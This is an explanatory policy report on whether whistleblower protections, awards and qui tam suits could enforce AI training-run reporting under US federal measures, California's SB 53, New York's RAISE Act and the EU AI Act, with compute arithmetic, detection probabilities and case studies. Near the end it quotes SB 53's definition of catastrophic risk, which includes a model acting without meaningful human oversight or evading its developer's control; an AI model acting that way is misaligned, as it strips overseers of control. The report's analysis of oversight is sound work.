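# Whistleblower protections and rewards as a way to enforce AI training-run reporting

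## What training-run reporting requires, and where it is law

Training-run reporting is a legal duty on AI developers to tell a public authority when they plan, carry out or finish a very large training run, and to provide specified facts about it. The duty depends on developers telling the truth, because training runs take place on private computers in data centres and officials have limited means of noticing one that a developer does not disclose. Some employees, contractors, outside evaluators and suppliers' staff know about the run directly from their work. Whistleblower laws come from older fields such as securities and government contracting, where legislatures use them to draw out information that only insiders have. How far the law can rely on insiders here depends first on what developers must report, which in most places is less than one might expect.

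### How to count a run

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, by learning from data or feedback. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which average somewhat less than an English word. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Lawmakers have settled on total FLOP as a trigger for reporting because a developer can calculate it before the finished model can be tested, though it is a rough proxy for what the model will be able to do.

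There are two common ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model and its data:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more. Training a model with 10^12 (a trillion) parameters on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

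The other estimate starts from the hardware:

total FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they deliver. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second each would together deliver 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second and reach 10^26 FLOP after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

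The estimates draw on different records. Research staff know the parameter and token counts, while the people who run or rent out the data centre know the chips and the hours. A developer who wants to understate a run convincingly has to make both sets of records match the false figure.

### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States came close to a general reporting duty in 2023 and 2024. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President demand information from industry for the national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),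 the Commerce office that administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

BIS then proposed making the one-off survey a recurring requirement, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Anyone conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning one within the next six months, would have had to notify the bureau by email each quarter. BIS would then have sent questions, to be answered within 30 days, about the training, its physical and digital security, who held the model's parameters, and the results of tests in which staff try to make the model misbehave. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

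The draft's definitions affected what developers had to report. "Training run" covered any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid reporting by calling the later stages something else. A note specified that one multiply-accumulate, a multiplication and an addition that chips perform as a single step, counts as two operations. If developers could have counted it as one, the trillion-parameter model above would have come to about 5 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. BIS also wanted reports on computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. The 50,000-chip cluster in the example peaks at half that, so its owner would not have had to report it, even though two months of training on it would produce a reportable run.

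The proposal never bound anyone. President Trump's administration revoked the 2023 order on its first day in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). The Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda, which Export Compliance Daily reproduced in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage", but no final rule appears to have followed.

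### What the newer federal measures ask for

As of October 2026, no federal law specifically requires developers to report training runs. Three presidential measures since December 2025 touch on the subject, but none makes reporting mandatory.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would preempt (override) conflicting state laws, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. The same order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. For now, developers can't be sure how long the state duties described below will last. A bipartisan draft in Congress would also temporarily suspend some of those duties, according to a Pillsbury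 (2026) briefing.

The order of 2 June 2026 deals more directly with the models themselves, inviting developers to let the government test their most powerful systems for up to 30 days before release. It rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A classified benchmark determines which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Even if the scheme were compulsory, it would not amount to training-run reporting, because it covers models based on what they can do, whereas a reporting law covers them based on how much computation went into training them. The government's access is also tied to release, so a model that stays inside the company might never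 be tested.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the President and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. None of these layers is a filing with a public authority, and no reporting law backs the agreement if a company ignores its auditor.

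One legal constraint does apply to voluntary schemes, because a developer that chooses to describe a run to the government can be prosecuted for lying about it. A general federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, makes it an offence to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency on a matter within its jurisdiction, even if the speaker was free to say nothing.

### State law: SB 53 and its neighbours

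California has the most developed state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, has heavier duties. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) creates four main reporting duties.

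| Document | Who owes it | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | The developer's website | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The developer's website | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
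| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

For an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

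None of the four documents has to state how many FLOP a training run used, when it began or where it took place, so they do not form a general register of training runs. The basic transparency report covers such things as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. It is due only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to others. Giving the model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold could therefore train a model past 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house and not have to produce any of the documents for California unless a critical safety incident occurred. A large developer in the same position would still have to produce a framework and the quarterly summaries.

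Crossing 10^26 operations thus changes a company's legal position, but the company has no duty to announce it. The state keeps no list of the companies covered, so outsiders have had to rely on public information. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the research institute LawAI could identify only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. The legislature seems to have seen the problem, because the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to weigh whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, full text in the legal archive AGORA).

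New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and WXXI News (2026). Registration gives the state a list of companies, which California lacks, but not a list of training runs. Illinois has its own frontier-AI measure, SB 315.

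### The European notification duty

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a register. Under Articles 51 and 52, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies allocate chips and budget for a large run in advance, the two weeks can start before training ends, and perhaps before it begins. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of such models since 2 August 2026.

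The European threshold is one-tenth of the American ones, and the 50,000-chip cluster would cross it in under six days. Later training on the same model also counts towards the total. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must notify the Commission first. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it can designate that model as carrying systemic risk, so a tip from an insider could lead to a designation. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it treats as carrying systemic risk.

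This still falls short of a true register of runs. Providers give notice of models rather than runs, so an abandoned run may go unrecorded. The Act regulates models placed on the European market, so it is less clear whether it covers a model that a developer trains elsewhere and keeps for its own use.

### Three ways a report can fail

A developer may train past the threshold and not report it. In Europe, failing to report is itself the breach. In California, the breach is failing to produce the documents required once a run crosses 10^26 operations, so whoever alleges it must show that the run was large enough. Anyone can see that a company's website has no framework on it, but only insiders can supply the size of the run. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have partly addressed this problem. A company that had once notified BIS would have had to file in each of the next seven quarters, even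 if only to affirm that it had nothing to report. To hide a run during that time, it would have had to miss a visible deadline or sign a false statement. The requirement would not have applied to a developer that had never filed.

A developer makes a **false report** when it files or publishes something untrue, such as half the real number of tokens. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and forbids large developers to misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. A wrong FLOP figure would breach these rules only if it concerned one of those subjects. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A dispute is therefore likely to depend on what managers knew when they signed, and internal messages are better evidence of that than any measurement of the computers.

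Omitting later training is the easiest reporting failure to commit without an outright lie, because the original figure may have been correct. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters using 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so generating 10^13 tokens of answers uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Learning from 2 × 10^12 of those tokens, at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, uses another 1.2 × 10^25. The total is 1.12 × 10^26, which makes the company a frontier developer. If it counts the learning step but not the generation of answers, it arrives at 9.2 × 10^25 and appears to remain outside the law.

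SB 53 includes "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in the total. That wording reads more naturally as covering the attempts too, but the statute does not settle the point, and a developer could claim in good faith to have read it the other way. Separate teams also often handle the original run and the later stages, so it is quite possible that no employee has seen both numbers.

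### Protection, awards and private suits

An insider who knows of any of these failures may have several reasons to keep quiet, and the law has a different tool for each. The most obvious reason is fear of retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting or other harm in response to speaking. Whistleblower protection makes certain reports protected disclosures, which the law shields from reprisal based on who made them, what they concern and who received them. At best, though, protection leaves insiders about where they started, and many people will not risk a career for that. A whistleblower award gives them something to gain. The government pays a person whose information led to a successful enforcement action, usually on condition that the information was original, meaning that it came from the person's own knowledge or analysis and was new to the agency. The remaining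 obstacle is that an authority may receive a good report and do nothing with it because it lacks staff, expertise or interest. A qui tam suit lets a private person, the relator, sue in the government's name and keep a share of the money recovered. A legislature can adopt any of these tools without the others. In SB 53, California gave employees protection but offered no award, and only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

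## What insiders can reveal that audits miss

Protection, awards and private suits all depend on somebody in or near the company knowing that a report is missing or wrong. For a very large training run, somebody usually does, because the work takes many people and leaves records in several departments. But far fewer people can recognise a false report, because they have to know both what happened and what the company told the government.

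### Who would know

| Failure | People likely to know | Ordinary records that would conflict with the report | Would an auditor who sees only the developer's material find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported run | Cluster engineers, researchers, finance staff, cloud account managers | Job logs, chip reservations, cloud invoices | Probably not, since there is no filing to test and the developer picks which projects to show |
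| False report | Researchers who know the parameter and token counts, staff who drafted the filing, managers who signed it | Training settings, run logs, drafts and messages about the filing | Sometimes, if the material includes two records that disagree |
| Omitted later training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning teams, outside evaluators | Version histories, later computing bills, dated test reports | Only if the auditor asks what happened after the original run |

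Each of these people knows part of what happened in a training run. Cluster engineers, who schedule jobs and replace failed chips, may know that one job used 50,000 chips for two months without knowing which model it produced. Finance staff see the cost but may not be able to separate training from the computing that serves customers. The 58-day run in the earlier example uses about 69 million chip-hours, which comes to nearly $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A cloud account manager, who works for another company, knows what the developer reserved and paid for, but often not why. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, rarely see computing records, but they know which versions they received and when.

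*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar list of witnesses for agreements between states. The list is longest for undeclared computing facilities, where it includes construction, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in procurement and legal departments. A false statement about a run the developer has acknowledged involves fewer people, mainly the researchers who worked on the run and the officials who ordered the deception. This is a problem for training-run reporting, because only a handful of people may know that a company put a wrong number on a form.

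Developers often keep several versions of a model in-house, so some employees witness later training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that insiders may use or develop "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public model. The people who make such a variant know that work continued after the original run, but they have no particular reason to know what total the company reported.

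### What an auditor can do with supplied documents

An auditor who works from the developer's own documents can catch honest mistakes and careless lies by comparing the two usual compute estimates. It is much harder to tell whether the documents are complete, because if a developer leaves out a whole project, every figure in the remaining files may still be correct. Financial auditors have the same problem with undisclosed accounts, which is one reason they write to a client's bank directly. An auditor of training runs could similarly ask the cloud provider or the chip supplier, but would need the developer's permission or a legal power to do so.

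More intrusive audits are possible in principle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level scale of AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. The top level includes short-notice inspections, hardware tests and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Ordinary site visits are feasible now, but they take a lot of labour and cover only the days when inspectors are present.

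An insider can make the cheaper kind of audit work much better. An engineer may know that a project existed but not whether it passed 10^26 FLOP. Once an auditor has the project's name, though, calculating its total compute is routine. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a company could forge documents for a financial audit, but it would need help from staff, so forgery is riskier where staff have somewhere to report it.

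### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose that n people know enough to report a failure and that each has the same probability p of doing so while it still matters. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 30 insiders each independently have a 2% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is about 45%. With 8 insiders it is about 15%, and each would need about a 7% chance of reporting to raise it to 45%. Nobody has measured how likely insiders at AI developers are to report, so these numbers are only illustrations, but they show how a reporting scheme could catch a good share of violations even if almost everyone keeps quiet.

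The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that insiders decide independently. Colleagues have the same managers, often hold shares in the same company, and may share a strong belief in its work. Suppose that nobody at half of all developers would ever report, while each insider at the other half has a 4% chance of doing so. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a report from a group of 30 falls from 45% to about 35%. If only one developer in ten has insiders willing to report, each with a 20% chance, it falls to about 10%. People may also be less likely to report when they expect a colleague to do it. If doubling the group to 60 halves each person's probability to 1%, the chance of a report stays at 45%. One person's decision to speak may instead encourage others, but by then the agency already has a tip.

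Dividing the work into compartments reduces the number of people who could recognize a false filing. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 2% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would exceed 99%. But headcounts can mislead, because someone who cleaned data for GPT-4 would not have known whether a filing about it was accurate. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check, in confidence, what their employer has declared about their own work. This seems too simple to stop determined deception, but it would help some employees recognize false filings, even if no one became more willing to report them. Publishing the reported figures would do the same at lower cost, where secrecy allows it.

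AI agents could further reduce the number of people who witness a run. If software agents write the training code, launch the jobs and monitor them, a run that once had 30 witnesses might have 8, and the chance of a report would drop from 45% to 15% even if each witness were as likely to report as before. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including senior managers, data-centre staff and those who supervise the agents. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train the agents to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them, though people at the company could remove that behaviour. The agents' logs might make a violation easier to prove once an investigator has a reason to read them.

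There is some evidence on how often secrets leak. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a similar model to test whether supposed scientific hoaxes could have stayed secret. It adds time:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here L(t) is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people keeping it, and p is each person's chance of leaking it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes took three exposed secrets, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each one came out, and solved for p.

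| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^-6 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^-6 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^-4 |

For 30 insiders over one year, these rates give a chance of exposure between about 0.01% and 0.7%, far below 45%. Part of the gap comes from the headcounts, which Grimes deliberately set too high to favour the conspirators. The 30,000 used for PRISM is the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the program, p would be a hundred times larger, and the chance of exposure with 30 insiders would be about 1.2% a year. The form of the equation explains much less of the gap. With a p of 2%, it gives about 37% after a year instead of 45%, because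 it treats a yearly probability as a rate.

Leaking in these cases also usually demanded more of people than reporting confidentially to a regulator would. But Grimes used only secrets that came out, which he concedes could make the estimates too high. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, in which he reuses the model, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a person who has kept quiet for five years is as likely to talk tomorrow as on the first day. Insiders at a developer seem unlikely to behave that way, because resignations, disputes and new colleagues change what a person is willing to do.

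So 2% looks optimistic for staff who have no legal protection and no obvious place to report. But p can change. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members lose little and gain a lot by defecting. Protection and awards would both make a conspiracy to file a false report more defectible, though how much awards increase reporting is a separate empirical question.

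### How far to trust a tip

A tip may be wrong. If developers misreport 5 of 100 large runs and insiders correctly flag 40% of those 5, that produces 2 correct tips. If insiders also send a mistaken or malicious tip for 3% of the 95 properly reported runs, that adds an average of 2.85 false tips. About 41% of the tips (2 of 4.85) would then be correct.

The tip has raised the probability of a violation from 5% to 41%, which is too low for an agency to penalise a company but easily justifies a request for records. The absence of a tip is much weaker evidence. Of the 95 or so runs that nobody complains about, 3 are still misreported, so silence lowers the probability only from 5% to about 3%. The result depends heavily on how common misreporting is. If developers misreport just 1 run in 100, about 12% of tips are right.

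Many false tips would probably be honest mistakes. An engineer who sees 50,000 chips busy for two months may conclude that the company has trained a reportable model, when the cluster was running several smaller jobs or answering customers' requests. A researcher may count operations by a different convention from the one in the law. Under the same assumptions, a second, independent tip about the same run raises the probability to about 90%. Two colleagues who heard the same rumour are not independent sources, but a researcher and a cloud account manager at another company probably are.

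The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds, so an agency should be able to look into every plausible tip. To be checkable, a tip would in practice have to identify records that an official can request. The project's internal name, the cluster, the dates and the system that holds the job logs are more useful than a general claim that the company is hiding something.

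Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run, but a cluster engineer says the run held 50,000 chips for 58 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 10^26 FLOP, so the reported figure implies 20% utilisation. There may be an innocent reason, such as long breakdowns or other work on the same chips, which an agency can check against logs and invoices. Records held outside the company are especially useful because the developer can't easily change them. It also helps if the insider separates what they saw from what they inferred, since the agency can then confirm the observation even if the inference is wrong.

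An agency can also discourage careless tips. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) points out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes whistleblowers swear that their information is truthful and bars people who file frivolous reports from filing more.

### Who finds wrongdoing in other fields

In the best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 2,171 securities class actions filed against companies in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that looked frivolous, mainly because a judge had dismissed them or the settlement was under $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find out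 whose actions first led to its exposure.

In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed the fraud 17% of the time, compared with 13% each for the media and for regulators outside finance, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Access to inside information raised the probability that a given type of person would detect a fraud by 15 percentage points. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, that effect disappeared and the media's share rose to 24%, so the finding seems to support relying on insiders mainly in smaller cases. They concluded that the difficulty of finding information matters less in large cases because outsiders will go to a lot of trouble when enough is at stake.

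The 17% is probably an undercount. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the exposure, so in the Enron case they named the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember. They could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others they credited. Auditors may also do better than 10% when their duties are clearer. Their share rose from 6% to 24% after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and a stricter auditing standard in October 2002. An AI auditor whose contract does not cover unreported runs could similarly be expected to find few of them.

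A more recent survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), points the same way with larger numbers. It covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds. Internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15%, and external audits uncovered 3% at most. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Customers supplied 21% of the tips and vendors 11%, which is encouraging for a scheme also meant to draw tips from cloud providers and chip suppliers.

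In 90% of these cases, someone had stolen or misused the employer's assets, so an employee who spoke up was helping the employer, whereas an AI developer that files a false report is deceiving the government for its own benefit. Among whistleblowers in the survey who went to a person instead of a formal reporting channel, the largest group, 32%, told their direct supervisor. At an AI developer, that supervisor might have helped prepare the false report. Financial statement fraud is closer to the AI case because it also involves false reporting, but it made up only 6% of the sample and took a median of 24 months to come to light. By then, a two-month training run would be long over. The report could still be corrected, but it would be too late to examine the model before the company used it.

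Neither source can show the share of all wrongdoing that employees reveal, because both include only cases that somebody found. Dyck and colleagues examined every suit that met their criteria, while ACFE relied on cases that examiners chose to submit.

### A weapons programme and a chip order

In one arms control case, insiders exposed what outsiders could only suspect. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system, then expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise.

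In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western agencies had believed. American and British officials visited several of the sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied that any weapons work had taken place. The visitors were in much the same position as an auditor who sees only what the company shows, but Pasechnik's account gave them an idea of where to look and what to doubt. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and supplied more detail, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

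The Biopreparat case is less encouraging about how soon insiders come forward. The program operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik left, with a staff commonly estimated at around 30,000. Grimes's method would put p, the chance that any one person leaks in a given year, at about 1.6 × 10^-6, lower than in any of his three cases. Most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and the state controlled their jobs and their travel. An American company has much less power over its employees, but a large staff alone doesn't guarantee an early warning.

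In a more recent case involving AI chips, an outside firm made the discovery. US export rules restrict the supply of advanced chips to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart, found that a Huawei Ascend processor appeared to contain a chip made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC told the US authorities after hearing from TechInsights, but by then, according to Grunewald, millions of chips had gone to China. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, a design company whose chip matched the one in Huawei's processor, and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TechInsights later found TSMC-made parts in several samples of a newer Huawei processor, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI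 Chips* (2025).

Grunewald argues that people at exporters, server manufacturers, distributors, resellers and data centres are well placed to notice such violations. That seems right for smuggling in general, but it is less clear who at TSMC could have reported this case, since someone who handled an order from Sophgo would not necessarily have known where the chips were going. TSMC says it cannot guarantee where its products end up (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*).

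TechInsights succeeded because it could obtain the processor and open it. Outsiders cannot inspect a training run this way. They can test a model once it is public, but its behaviour allows only a rough guess at how much computation its training used, and they cannot test a model that stays inside the company. Outside discovery is therefore likely to play a smaller part in enforcing training-run reporting than in enforcing export controls.

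### What the literature on AI agreements expects

Most recent work on verifying AI rules is about agreements between states, where the suspected violator may be a government with its own security services. This work generally treats whistleblowers as one of the few tools available now. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The technical layers still need substantial research, but Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as "relatively simple, precedented, and implementation-ready". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, but calls for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

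Insiders might reveal data centres and research that counting chips would miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. It projects that further tracing will leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for about 20 clusters the size of the earlier example, and suggests whistleblower programmes as a complement to other ways of finding hidden data centres. The greater concern in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is research that needs relatively few chips. According to that paper, AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. The paper calls for secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects.

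The main doubt is whether people would use these channels. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are, and a violator could rely on a small, closely watched group. They propose regular private meetings between relevant employees and the verifying authority, all of the same length so that a person who reports something does not stand out. A domestic regulator could adopt a simpler version by routinely interviewing a few engineers and finance staff at each developer. Interviews can also reveal inconsistencies even if nobody sets out to report anything.

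*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would void contract terms that restrict protected disclosures and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It would also permit inspections of suspected sites based on credible information. The inspection power is probably the most useful of these ideas for national law, because an agency can do little with a tip it has no power to investigate.

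Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend financial rewards, protection, anonymous reporting, advice for people still deciding whether to report, and enough staff and money to run the programme. Their cases are useful for understanding what whistleblowers go through, but cannot be used to estimate p because they leave out people who knew and kept quiet.

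Several of the most useful witnesses to a training run, including cloud account managers and many evaluators, do not work for the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identified how to treat contractors and other outside parties as a central question for AI whistleblower law.

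## Who is protected today: SB 53 and comparable laws

The law protects a witness who discloses a misreported training run only if the disclosure meets all of its conditions on who the witness is, what the report is about, who receives it and how good the grounds for it are. An engineer with accurate information about a hidden run can meet the other three conditions and still lose protection by taking the information to a newspaper.

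### Two statutes and two tiers in California

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, applies to employers in every industry. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply only to frontier developers. The table compares section 1102.5 (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2026) with section 1107.1, the core of the new chapter (FindLaw, 2026).

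| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Any employee | A covered employee, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| Subject | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A catastrophic risk that puts the public in specific and substantial danger, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules |
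| Recipient | A government or law-enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation | Reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses the danger or the violation |

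Together, the two statutes protect any employee who reports a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53 such as a missing transparency report. Only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves other employees' right to report SB 53 violations under the older statute.

Most reports about training runs would be violation reports, because a missing filing is a breach whether or not the model is dangerous. The protection for these reports therefore extends only as far as the developer's legal duties. SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose how many FLOP a run used, so an engineer who tells the Attorney General that a company blog post gave half the real figure may not be reporting a violation. An employee of a smaller frontier developer that trains a model past 10^26 FLOP and keeps it in-house may also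 have no violation to report, because the company may not have to give California any documents.

Federal law fills part of this gap. Knowingly giving a federal agency a materially false figure is a crime even when the report is voluntary, and section 1102.5 protects any California employee who reports the crime. But section 1102.5 covers only violations of state, federal and local law. It does not protect an employee in San Francisco who tells the European Commission that a model went unreported, unless the same facts also suggest a violation of American law.

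An employee does not have to be right to be protected. In the earlier example, the developer's model passes 10^26 FLOP only if the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning counts towards the total. An employee who uses the higher count probably has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, even if a court later accepts the lower one.

Section 1107.1 applies only if the employer is in fact a frontier developer. If the court adopts the lower count and the company has trained no other model past the threshold, the section does not protect a covered employee. The employee would have to rely on section 1102.5, which binds every employer.

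The older section also helps people involved in a false filing in other ways. It bars employers from punishing someone who refuses to take part in a violation, which would help a researcher told by a manager to enter the wrong token count. It also bars retaliation against someone the employer thinks may report. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a disclosure can qualify for protection even if the recipient already knew the information, so the section also protects a second engineer who confirms a colleague's tip.

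### Catastrophic risk and covered employees

A covered employee who reports a danger instead of a violation has to connect it to a catastrophic risk. Under the Labor Code, there must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a foundation model will play a material part in causing serious harm in a single incident, through the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases it. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come about in one of three ways:

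- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes dangers from information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model made no material contribution. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. In the full text at AGORA, the Labor Code definition refers to foundation models in general, while SB 53's definition for developers' own duties refers to frontier models. So once a company has crossed 10^26 FLOP with one model, its covered employees can also report dangers from its smaller models.

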